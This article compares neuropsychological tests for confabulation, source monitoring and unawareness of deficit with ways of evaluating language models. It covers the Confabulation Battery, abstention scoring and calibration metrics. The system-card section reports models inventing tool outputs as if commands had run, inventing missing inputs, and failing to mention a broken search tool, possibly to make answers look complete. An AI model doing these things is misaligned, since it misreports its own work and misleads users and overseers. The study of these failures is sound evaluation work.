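# Clinical tests for confabulation, source monitoring and unawareness of deficit as templates for evaluating language models

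## Confabulation, source-monitoring failure and anosognosia

Brain damage can cause people to give false information about their past, their memories or their abilities without meaning to mislead. Clinicians distinguish three such failures. In confabulation, a person produces a false statement or memory and believes it. In a source-monitoring failure, a person remembers a piece of information but not where it came from. In anosognosia, a person does not notice an impairment that is obvious to everyone else. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, have built tests for all three.

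Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make errors that look similar. They produce fluent false answers, attribute claims to the wrong document, and misreport what they can do. Some researchers use the clinical terms for these errors, and some evaluations of models closely resemble the clinical tests.

### Confabulation

Moscovitch's *Confabulation* includes part of an interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread damage to both frontal lobes after surgery for a brain haemorrhage. HW said he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. He noticed that this was odd ("Not bad for 4 months!") and explained that he and his wife had adopted them. HW still believed he had been married for four months after the interviewer told him that his record showed more than thirty years of marriage.

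Moscovitch classifies HW's first answer, four months, as a primary confabulation, meaning an honest reply to a question, and the story about adoption as a secondary one, which HW produced to reconcile the first answer with his knowledge that he had grown children.

Much of what such patients say was once true. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a man with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), which in his case resulted from heavy drinking. C said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, but he had held that job thirty years earlier. Some of his other statements had less basis in fact. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He also believed that his brother had moved abroad and had long been out of touch, when his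 brother was visiting every week.

Unlike liars, HW and C did not intend to deceive. They believed what they said, hence the old description of confabulation as "honest lying". A listener cannot always tell confabulation from lying, or even tell that anything is wrong. Moscovitch points out that the patient's story is often coherent and commonplace, and that a listener can discover it is false only from a relative or by checking it against other information from the patient.

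Confabulation is harder to distinguish from ordinary error, because healthy people also reconstruct the past from fragments and make mistakes. Moscovitch treats confabulation as an exaggerated form of this. On his account, the damage affects strategic retrieval, in which a person deliberately searches for a memory and then checks whether the result fits with what else they know. HW claimed four months of marriage and a son of 32, then laughed and carried on, where a healthy man would have stopped and corrected himself. Memory loss alone does not have this effect. According to Moscovitch, amnesic patients who can still search and check distort their memories no more than healthy people do. Confabulating patients also leave some gaps unfilled, and their most common error is to give no answer.

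In the clinic, hallucination means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. HW made errors in what he remembered and said, but he heard and saw nothing unusual. Delusion is closer to confabulation, but Moscovitch notes that some psychiatric patients fiercely defend elaborate belief systems, while most confabulating patients cling to a story or drop it without much concern. He makes an exception for patients who have begun to act on the story, because they may be hard to deflect. One of his patients treated the nurses as office staff. Another mistook the hospital for his workplace and repeatedly tried to leave for home in the evening.

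Cases like these led to the distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Bonhoeffer distinguished confabulations "of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory, from spontaneous, dream-like ones in 1901, and that Berlyne later wrote of "momentary" and "fantastic" confabulation. Kopelman gave the two types their present names in 1987. A provoked confabulation answers a question, and Kopelman regarded it as a normal response to a faulty memory, which a healthy person might also produce once a memory had faded. A spontaneous confabulation is unprompted. He thought it reflected incoherent, out-of-context retrieval of memories, which arises when frontal damage is added to amnesia.

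If Kopelman was right, a test made of questions samples only provoked confabulation. Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied both types in 16 amnesic patients. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators if they had ever acted on a confabulation, and measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, which are words a patient wrongly "recalled" from a list. They found a double dissociation, meaning that each type could occur without the other, and concluded that the two are separate disorders rather than milder and more severe forms of one. The sample was small, however, and acting on a false memory is not quite the same as volunteering one. Caetano and colleagues also cite clinical observation that patients who confabulate under questioning tend to do so unprompted as well. The two types are probably separable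 but often occur together.

### Source monitoring

In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome. A few minutes later she could recall some of its details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had merely passed through her mind. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) describes this case and reports another, in which an experimenter taught a young man with a head injury the answers to questions about little-known facts, such as who holds the world record for shaking hands (Theodore Roosevelt). Twenty minutes later the man still remembered more than half of the answers, but the probability that he remembered the source of a fact he had retained was only .11. He mostly said he had guessed the answer or read it in a newspaper or magazine. A matched control subject remembered the source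 of every fact he got right.

A person can keep the content of a memory and lose its origin. The usual explanation is the source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in 1993. Its central claim is that a memory has no label for its source. Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring* explains that people work out the source from the features that come to mind. Memories of things seen or heard tend to be rich in detail about perception, time and place, while memories of things imagined have less of this detail and more traces of mental effort, such as the work of forming an image. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that it came from the radio.

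Most such judgements are quick, but slower reasoning can overrule them. For example, a person may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then conclude that it didn't happen because Frank was out of town that day. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so the cues overlap, and an inference that usually works will sometimes fail. Right and wrong attributions come from the same process, so the error rate depends on more than the health of the person's memory. It rises when a person accepts weaker evidence, and when the sources resemble each other. People who had imagined words in a particular speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that they had heard that speaker say them.

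The framework covers three kinds of judgement, which Moseley, Mitrenga and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex*, illustrate with spoken words:

- External source monitoring tells outside sources apart: did this person say the word, or that one?
- Internal source monitoring tells inner sources apart: did I say the word aloud, or only imagine it?
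- Reality monitoring tells inner from outer: did I hear the word, or imagine it?

Moscovitch now considers confabulating patients' loss of source to be one symptom of a deeper problem with retrieval. He once described confabulation as source amnesia "magnified and extended to include a lifetime of experience", but later came to think this too simple. Misplaced memories can explain C's job as a technician, but some confabulations have no original memory behind them, and some concern history or geography rather than the patient's own past.

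### Anosognosia

The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word anosognosia in 1914 for stroke patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed. When he asked one of them what was wrong with her, she complained of a backache and phlebitis, an inflammation of the veins, but denied the paralysis. McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, quote a later description of such patients by Gerstmann. When the examiner asks the patient to lift both arms, he lifts the healthy one and insists that he has lifted the other as well.

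Clinicians now use "anosognosia" for unawareness of many other deficits, including blindness, memory loss and disordered speech. The unawareness can be selective. One 76-year-old woman in McGlynn and Schacter's review knew that her memory was poor and that her left arm was paralysed, but denied that her left leg was. In *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, Gainotti (2026) takes such cases to suggest that awareness depends at least partly on separate monitoring of each function. He also describes degrees of unawareness. Some patients cannot grasp that they have a disability, some recognise it only when a task goes wrong, and others can foresee difficulties without being fully aware of the deficit.

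Two other conditions can be mistaken for anosognosia. A patient may know about the paralysis but not care, which Babinski named anosodiaphoria. A patient may also know at some level but be unable to face it, which McGlynn and Schacter call motivated or defensive denial. They reserve "anosognosia" for people who cannot become aware of the deficit. Denial and anosognosia are hard to tell apart at the bedside because both kinds of patient say the same words. Gainotti, reviewing recent work, attributes a large role to motivation.

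Anosognosia overlaps with the other two failures. HW was unconcerned about both his wrong answers and his condition as a whole, and Moscovitch lists this unawareness among the typical features of confabulation. Garrison and colleagues cite findings that paralysed patients with anosognosia do worse at reality monitoring than those without it. But Babinski stressed that anosognosia can occur in a patient who does not confabulate, so a test for one cannot replace a test for the other.

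### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights slightly at each step to make the token that actually came next more probable. The weights end up holding a great deal of information about the world in diffuse form, but training does not require a record of which document supplied which fact.

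In ordinary use the weights stay fixed and the context window changes. The context window is the text the model can read when it produces its next token. It consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own output so far. The program picks one token at random according to the probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the function again. A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to pick a token other than the most probable one. If the function gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the token's probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

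Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives "Canberra" a probability of .90 and "Sydney" .08. About one run in twelve will then name Sydney, although nothing in the model or the question has changed. Halving the temperature squares the odds between the two, from about 11 to 1 to about 127 to 1. Once the model has produced "Sydney", the word becomes part of the context from which it generates the rest of the answer.

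A model trained only in this way continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer people prefer more likely. This stage also affects how often the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* repeats the common explanation that models give false answers because training has rewarded fluent answers over abstention. Many current models also write out long working before they answer, and this working enters the context window too.

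A model's answer can draw on its weights, its context window or both, and neither works much like a patient's memory. A patient has to remember a list of words that a psychologist reads aloud, whereas the same list in a prompt stays in the context window throughout the test. Some chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next, but de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe this as an explicit store that the user controls, with no continuously updated model of the self behind it.

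### The name "confabulation" for model errors

Machine learning researchers usually call false or unsupported output "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that the word implies perception, whereas a language model has no sensory experience to be mistaken about and is, in their phrase, "making things up". They propose "confabulation", which they define as the production of a false memory without intent to deceive, though they concede that the term is less familiar and less evocative. De Boer and colleagues agree with the choice of word, but argue that while language models and people who confabulate both fill gaps with something coherent, the mechanisms differ fundamentally. They also exclude errors that a model has learned from false training data, because in those cases the model is misinformed rather than confabulating.

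*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulation differently, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. In the paper's example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). This definition excludes consistent misconceptions, failures of reasoning, and false statements that a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

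*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" more broadly, for any fluent, plausible but false scientific text. Its 1,001 examples are genuine answers from an internet science forum that the researchers had a model corrupt by negating a fact or swapping a term. A clinician would be unlikely to call these confabulations, because the falsehoods were deliberate. Results about "confabulation" in models therefore have to be interpreted according to each study's definition, since a method that catches arbitrary answers may miss a misconception that the model repeats every time.

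### What it means for a test to transfer

A clinical score is useful because of the conclusion it supports. When C says "two days" after ten weeks in hospital, the clinician can infer that he has lost track of events because his memory has failed. The clinician tacitly assumes that C was there for all ten weeks, that a healthy adult would know roughly how long he had been there, and that C understood the question and tried to answer it.

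A tester could ask a chatbot a similar question, such as how long ago the user last wrote. If the context window holds no dates, the model has no information from which to work out the answer. A confident "two days" then shows that the model answered when it should have abstained, but not that its memory failed, because it had no memory of when the user wrote. The scorer would mark both replies as false and count them equally in a total, even though they support different conclusions.

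A clinical test design transfers to language models if its score supports the same kind of conclusion about a model as about a patient. Whether a design meets this criterion is a narrower question than whether words like "confabulation" fit models at all. The criterion is also stricter than usefulness. A count of a chatbot's false answers may be useful for estimating how often it will mislead its users, even if the count supports no conclusion about memory.

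## Questions that should be answered "I don't know"

C's doctors could tell that "two days" was false because they knew when he had arrived in hospital. A tester can also ask about something the person almost certainly cannot know, so that any definite answer is an invention. The Confabulation Battery, which the memory researcher Gianfranco Dalla Barba and his co-workers have used in various forms since the 1990s, includes the question "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?" A healthy adult will normally say no.

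### The Confabulation Battery

The Battery consists of 165 questions, 15 in each of eleven domains. *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2016) sets them out in full. In the domain names, "episodic" memory is memory for particular events, and "semantic" memory is general knowledge, including knowledge about oneself.

| Domain | What the questions ask about | Personal or impersonal |
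|---|---|---|
| Personal semantic memory | Age, date of birth, address, number of children | Personal |
| Episodic memory | Events in the patient's own past | Personal |
| Orientation in time and place | The date, the time of day, where the patient is | Personal |
| Linguistic semantic memory | The meanings of words, taken from an intelligence test | Impersonal |
| Recent general semantic memory | People and events in the news over the last ten years | Impersonal |
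| Contemporary general semantic memory | Famous people and events from 1940 to 1990, such as Paris in May 1968 | Impersonal |
| Historical general semantic memory | Famous people and events before 1900, such as those of 1789 | Impersonal |
| Semantic plans | Public events likely in the next ten years, such as a medical breakthrough | Impersonal |
| Episodic plans | The patient's own future, such as what he or she will do tomorrow | Personal |
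| "I don't know" semantic | Facts that healthy people cannot supply, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did | Impersonal |
| "I don't know" episodic | Details that healthy people cannot recall, such as the events of March 13, 1985 | Personal |

The tester asks the questions in a semi-random order that mixes unanswerable ones with ordinary ones. Raters place each answer in one of four categories: correct, wrong, "I don't know" or confabulation. They check what patients say about their past against information from relatives. In the last two domains, "I don't know" counts as correct. In the other nine it is a separate category, so a patient who admits to having forgotten something is neither right nor confabulating.

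Under these rules, nobody can do well by always or never saying "I don't know". Saying it to all 165 questions would produce no confabulations, but only 30 correct answers. A person who never said it could answer at most 135 questions correctly and would have to invent answers to the other 30.

### Where an error becomes a confabulation

A patient who gives the wrong date may be making an ordinary error rather than confabulating. Dalla Barba and colleagues know of no adequate external criterion for telling the two apart, and they write that "an arbitrary decision necessarily had to be made". For questions about time, they set numerical limits. An answer is a confabulation if it is off by more than five years, one season, two months, ten days of the month, three days of the week or four hours, and any other wrong answer is an error. If a patient tested in May 2016 gave the year as 2011, that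 was an error, but 2010 would have been a confabulation. No two days of the week are more than three days apart if one counts the shorter way round, so a wrong weekday can count as a confabulation only if the raters count in one direction.

For all the other questions, four raters independently scored minor distortions as errors and major departures from the expected answer as confabulations, whatever the content. They agreed on every answer, and Dalla Barba and colleagues remark that the decision was "never puzzling". This agreement shows that the raters shared a sense of what a large discrepancy is, but not that large and small discrepancies have different causes. They probably also agreed partly because the patients were all severe confabulators, whose answers may seldom have been borderline.

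Questions about the future need the same kind of judgement because they have no correct answer yet. One patient, who was in hospital in a wheelchair, said he was going to work the next day. The raters could call this a confabulation because it contradicted his situation.

### Results from patients and healthy people

The 2016 study compared 13 patients with 13 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients had become amnesic and begun to confabulate after strokes, head injuries, haemorrhages, loss of oxygen and other damage. All could repeat at least five digits and seemed to speak and understand speech normally, so they probably didn't lose track of the questions. They took the Battery twice, about a year apart on average.

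The patients confabulated 471 times in the first session and 396 times in the second, or about 22% and 18% of their answers. The difference was not statistically significant. The healthy participants gave more correct answers in every domain and confabulated only occasionally.

Episodic memory was the patients' weakest domain, with the fewest correct answers and the most confabulations. Each patient confabulated on at least six of its 15 questions. They confabulated least when they defined words, gave the date or place, or predicted public events. The two "I don't know" domains produced the most correct answers, followed by personal facts such as age and address. The patients therefore did worse on episodic questions about their lives, which a healthy person could have answered, than on the questions meant to elicit confabulation.

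The content of the confabulations suggests a reason. More than a third were habits that the patient presented as particular events. For example, when asked about the previous day, hospitalised confabulators often describe going to work or having dinner at home as usual. Patients can draw on routine to answer a question about yesterday, but perhaps not one about a date in 1985. True events moved to the wrong time or place made up another 19%. Most of the rest were confusions between related events or people, or plausible fabrications with no recognisable link to real events.

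Some patients fail the unanswerable questions. Dalla Barba and Decaix used the question about March 1985 as the title of a 2009 case report on "confabulatory hypermnesia", a seeming excess of memory. But these 30 questions are probably not the most sensitive part of the Battery for most confabulating patients. They are useful mainly for showing whether a patient answers everything.

The study also gives some evidence against the theory that frontal damage turns amnesia into confabulation. Four of the 13 patients did badly on a test of frontal functions, but none of the four confabulated more than the other patients. Dalla Barba and colleagues conclude that frontal impairment is an unlikely explanation for their results, though four patients are too few to settle the question.

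A clinician using the Battery needs to know how often "sporadically" means. *The confabulation battery* (Dalla Barba, 2018) provides norms from healthy French and Italian participants and instructions for adapting the questions to other languages and cultures. Norms are especially important for the unanswerable questions, because whether anyone knows the answer depends on the population. The questions can also become dated, as with "Who is Ben Laden?", a 2016 example of a question about recent news.

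The full Battery is long, and confabulating patients fail mostly in one part of it. *Screening for confabulations with the confabulation screen* (Dalla Barba, 2020) describes a version with only ten questions, all about episodic memory. Thirty confabulating patients and 97 healthy people took both this Confabulation Screen and the full Battery. People who confabulated more on the Screen also confabulated more on the Battery's questions about their past, their plans and their orientation in time and place, but not on its impersonal questions. The link with the Battery's episodic questions is unsurprising, since the Screen also tests episodic memory. The links with plans and orientation are better evidence that the Screen can detect a wider disturbance in how patients place themselves in time. The Screen also separated patients from healthy people well, and the paper proposes cut-off scores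 for clinics and for research.

### Missing files, broken tools and false premises

Language models face several kinds of question that they should not answer directly. Some rest on a false premise. For example, if a user asks why Marie Curie turned down her second Nobel Prize, the model should reply that she accepted it. Other prompts refer to something missing, such as an attachment the user forgot to upload or a tool the model does not have, and the model should point this out. In a closed-book test, a model answers factual questions without looking anything up. These questions have answers, but the model may not know them, so testers count abstentions separately from errors.

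Developers publish results of such tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model responded honestly to 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When a prompt lacked its attachment or contained a blank placeholder, Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material 93.8% of the time.

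The change was much larger for requests that went beyond the model's capabilities, such as using a tool it lacked. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of these cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote out a command and then its result, as if a database had run it. They probably did this because they were trained to continue text, and in most text of this kind the output comes straight after the command. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, so a newer model is not always better at admitting what it cannot do.

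OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simpler version of the same test. The model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the final answer fails to mention this. With both models set to reason for as long as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. This is a clear improvement, but the ratio doesn't show how common the fault is, since the rates could be 50% and 5% or 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions its products use to discourage this behaviour, so users should encounter it less often.

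Another OpenAI test uses real conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measures whether the new model makes any error at all and whether it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The test somewhat favours new models because it includes only conversations in which an older model failed. A new model that made errors just as often, but in other conversations, would still look better.

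For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used a less scripted method. One model plays the user and can invent tools and their results, and another scores the transcripts. Each model's scores are based on about 4,100 investigations. One measure, "input hallucination", covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous Claude models. However, inventing a file resembles a failure on the Battery's "I don't know" questions, while misdescribing a real one does not. Anthropic also warns that some of these scores depend on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. The comparison does not include the next model, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing by November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

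These failures may not all be confabulations, because confabulation excludes an intent to deceive. OpenAI lists the broken search tool under deception, and Anthropic groups input hallucination with its measures of dishonesty. A model that does not mention the broken tool may have failed to take account of it, or may have left it out so that the answer would look complete, and the score is the same in either case. A clinician can usually dismiss the suspicion of lying. HW, for instance, had nothing to gain from claiming four months of marriage, and he supplied the contradictory facts himself. The suspicion is harder to dismiss with a model, because training on human preferences may reward answers that merely look complete.

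### How many points an abstention is worth

On closed-book factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reports a net score slightly below that of Mythos 5, within the margin of error. Whether this is progress depends on how harmful wrong answers are.

Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away *k* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

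*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is better than the 0 points for abstaining when *p*(1 + *k*) is greater than *k*, or in other words when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

With a penalty of 1, a model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 75%. With no penalty, the model should always guess. OpenAI made this last point in a September 2025 post, which brainai-pro's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) summarises. OpenAI argued that standard evaluations measure only accuracy, so they reward guessing and can push models towards confident errors. It proposed penalising such errors and giving credit for appropriate abstentions.

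The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. For example, one model might answer all 100 questions on a test and get 60 right and 40 wrong, while another gets 55 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 35.

| Penalty *k* | Confidence needed to answer | Bold model's score | Cautious model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | 25 |
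| 9 | 0.90 | −300 | −35 |

The bold model scores higher only if the penalty is below one sixth of a point, because it gives five more right answers but thirty more wrong ones. At a penalty of 9, even the cautious model would have scored higher by answering no questions, because only 85% of its answers were right and breaking even requires 90%. If Anthropic's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, then Claude Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers than Claude Mythos 5 and roughly as many more wrong ones, so it would score higher on a test with no penalty and lower on a test with a penalty of 3.

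A model can apply the right confidence threshold for answering only if the tester states the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering at 60% confidence is sensible if the penalty is small and reckless if it is large. If the penalty isn't stated, a low rate of abstention might mean that the model misjudges how likely its answers are to be correct, or only that it answers as if the penalty were small. The second is a response bias, a tendency to favour one kind of response whatever the evidence.

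Patients do not receive a scoring rule either. The clinician relies on a shared understanding of when an adult should say "I don't know", and norms from healthy people show roughly where that point lies. The Battery needs no penalty for errors, because it records correct answers, errors, confabulations and "I don't know" separately. Evaluations of models could do the same and let readers choose their own penalty. A hospital might want a much larger one than someone looking for quiz ideas.

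### Deciding what a model should not know

The Battery's mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions works as well for models as for patients. It exposes a subject who always answers or always declines, whatever the reason. A test made up only of prompts with missing files would give a score of 100% to a useless model that told every user the attachment was missing. The remedy is to pair each prompt with a copy that includes the file, and to give credit only if the model does the task when the file is present and reports the problem when it is missing. The broken search tool test needs a similar control, in which the search works and the model has no reason to apologise.

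The answer key is harder to carry over. The question about Marilyn Monroe's father is in the Battery because healthy people cannot answer it. But biographers have identified him as Charles Stanley Gifford, and a model trained on much of the internet may well give that answer. The model would not be confabulating, even though the answer in the key is "I don't know". Norms from healthy people do not help, because what they do not know is a poor guide to what a model has learned. The tester also cannot simply look through the weights to find out whether a fact is there.

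Testers can avoid the difficulty by asking about things no model can know, such as the contents of a file that nobody attached or the birthplace of a person the tester has just made up. For these questions, the tester can be surer of the correct answer than a clinician, who has to rely on relatives to find out what the patient did last summer.

Questions about a personal past cause a different problem. A model asked what it did on March 13, 1985 should say that it did not exist then. "I don't know" is less accurate because it implies that the model did something that day, yet the Battery would score it as fully correct. Questions about the model's children or its plans for tomorrow have the same flaw.

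For a language model, orientation questions become questions about missing context, like the one about how long ago the user last wrote. Anthropic gives June 2026 as Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff. Suppose a user asks in December what month it is, and the prompt gives no date, so the model replies "June". The Battery's rule counts this as a confabulation because it is off by more than two months, but it may be a reasonable guess from old information.

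Of the Battery's 165 questions, 75 concern the patient's own life or present situation. Patients confabulate more on these than on the rest, and the ten-question Screen consists entirely of them. Testers of models have to drop or rewrite these questions, although they best identify confabulating patients. A tester could write a diary for an imaginary person, place it in the context window and ask about days it does not cover. This would be a fair test of whether the model admits to a gap, but not of its memory, because the diary would remain in the context window.

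The Battery's boundary between error and confabulation also doesn't work for language models. The Battery classes a wrong answer as a confabulation if it is far enough from the right one, on the assumption that the patient should have noticed a large discrepancy. A model's wrong answer can be just as arbitrary when the discrepancy is small. In the sotorasib example, the right answer (KRAS G12C) and the wrong one (KRAS G12D) differ by a single letter, so a rater who went by the size of the discrepancy might well have scored the wrong answer as an error rather than a confabulation.

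## Measuring fluency and confidence apart from accuracy

The Battery's four categories do not record how a patient delivers an answer. "2010, maybe?" and "2010, of course" get the same mark, although a patient who gives the second answer is more likely to mislead his family and to act on his mistake. Schnider (2003) describes a patient in Berne who was convinced of being in Bordeaux. The patient admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

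Clinicians score delivery and accuracy separately because a well-delivered answer can be false and a poorly delivered one can be true. Delivery includes at least fluency, which is how easily the words flow, and confidence, which is how sure the speaker is.

### Fluent speech with little content

The clearest case for a separate fluency score comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Wernicke's aphasia, the best-known fluent form, speak with normal speed and melody, but many of their words are wrong or invented, and a listener learns little. They also have trouble understanding speech and often do not notice that they are making no sense. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out much of the grammar, but they may still get their point across in a few words.

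In the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard test, the patient answers a few simple questions and describes a picture. The tester scores the same sample of speech separately for information and fluency, each from 0 to 10. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia score high for fluency but low for information, which helps the clinician identify the type of aphasia.

A fluency score is informative only if the subjects tested differ in fluency, and language models hardly do. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that current models are fluent by default, so how plausible an output sounds no longer distinguishes it from others. Fluency would not have identified the confabulating patients in Dalla Barba's study either, since they spoke normally. For both groups, confidence is more useful to measure than fluency.

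### Kopelman's comparison with healthy people

Kopelman's 1987 study, which introduced the terms "provoked" and "spontaneous" confabulation, compared patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, patients with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people. Participants listened to a short story and tried to recall it, and Kopelman examined the details they added or distorted. Healthy people remember a story too well at first for a fair comparison, so Kopelman also examined their recall after a long delay, when their memories had weakened. Their errors then resembled those of the patients.

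This comparison is the evidence for his view that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a faulty memory. The argument depends on comparing people whose memories are about equally weak. Two language models should likewise know about the same number of answers, because otherwise a difference in how they fail may reflect only a difference in knowledge.

Kopelman's *Disorders of memory* (2002) describes spontaneous confabulation as a persistent, unprovoked outpouring of false memories, often held with firm conviction and sometimes bizarre. One patient, AB, believed that her parents often visited her in hospital, though one had been dead for 4 years and the other for 20. She also said that her brother was a doctor who lived on the 24th floor of the building, which had twelve floors. Provoked confabulations are fleeting errors by comparison, although Kopelman adds that they can be striking.

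In Schnider's account, conviction and elaborate detail often accompany spontaneous confabulation but do not define it. He complains that modern authors often call a confabulation spontaneous because it is fantastic or grandiose. His own group required a patient to confabulate without an external trigger, to seem convinced and to have acted on a confabulation at least occasionally. A confabulation given in answer to a question therefore did not count as spontaneous, however convinced the patient seemed.

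Schnider's group also found that patients who produced more provoked confabulations, measured as false words when recalling a list, tended to recall more of the real words. These patients also did better at a verbal fluency task, in which people produce as many words as they can. Schnider concludes that provoked confabulations are a trade-off for recalling more, meaning that patients who offer more words make more errors along with giving more correct answers.

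### Confidence in false memories

In 2006, Asaf Gilboa, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues studied confidence more directly in patients who had survived a ruptured aneurysm (a burst swelling in an artery) near the frontal lobes. Some of these patients confabulated, and they were highly confident in their false memories. Gilboa and colleagues attributed this partly to a faulty "feeling of rightness", a quick, intuitive sense that whatever has come to mind is what one was looking for. Healthy people use this feeling to decide whether a memory needs checking. If the feeling is strong for a false memory, a person may never start the slower process of checking it.

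People without brain damage can also be highly confident in false memories. Schacter (1998), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory*, reviews experiments in which people study lists of related words and later "recognise" a related word that was never on the list. Both younger and older healthy adults were highly confident in these false memories, and older adults had more of them. A clinician therefore cannot diagnose confabulation from one confident error. It is more useful to test whether a person is more confident in true memories than in false ones.

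The same patient can tell true memories from false ones under some conditions but not others. BG, a man with damage to the right frontal lobe, wrongly recognised many words he had not studied. Schacter and his colleagues asked him to say "remember" if he recollected seeing the word, and "know" if it was merely familiar. BG said "remember" to most of the words he wrongly recognised, and when asked what he remembered, he tended to offer associations with other words or events from his life. In another experiment, after thinking about the meaning of each word while studying it, he said "remember" to more than 80% of the studied words and "know" to every word he wrongly recognised. BG could separate true memories from false ones when he had detailed memories of the studied words.

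### Calibration, gamma and the type 2 curve

Researchers measure the link between confidence and accuracy in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated person gives many answers at 90% confidence, about nine in ten will be right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, however high or low confidence is overall.

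Suppose that someone answers eight questions, rates each answer and gets four right:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 |

The average confidence is 75% and the accuracy is 50%, so this person is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Machine learning researchers often report the expected calibration error instead. They take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, then average the gaps, each weighted by the number of answers at that level. Here the result is 30 points, because the one answer at 80% confidence was right and its underconfidence no longer offsets the overconfidence at other levels.

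The Goodman–Kruskal gamma measures sensitivity. It compares every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A pair is concordant if the right answer has the higher confidence, discordant if the wrong answer does, and tied if they are equal. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

γ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*).

Ranked by confidence, each of the two right answers at 90% is above three wrong answers and tied with one. The right answer at 80% is above three and below one. The right answer at 60% is below two and tied with two. That makes 9 concordant pairs, 3 discordant pairs and 4 ties, so γ = (9 − 3)/(9 + 3) = .50. A gamma of 1 would mean that no wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one, and 0 would mean that confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

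Gamma ignores ties, so it depends on the rating scale. If the same person could answer only "sure" (for 80% or more) or "unsure", there would be 9 concordant pairs, 1 discordant pair and 6 ties, and gamma would rise to .80 even though the person's judgement had not improved.

The area under the type 2 curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with each tie counted as half a success. "Type 2" means that the task is to judge one's own answers rather than the questions. To draw the curve, a researcher plots, for each confidence level, the share of right answers at or above that level against the share of wrong answers at or above it. An area of .50 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the eight answers, the area is (9 + 2)/16, or about .69. On the two-point scale it is .75, so it changes less than gamma does.

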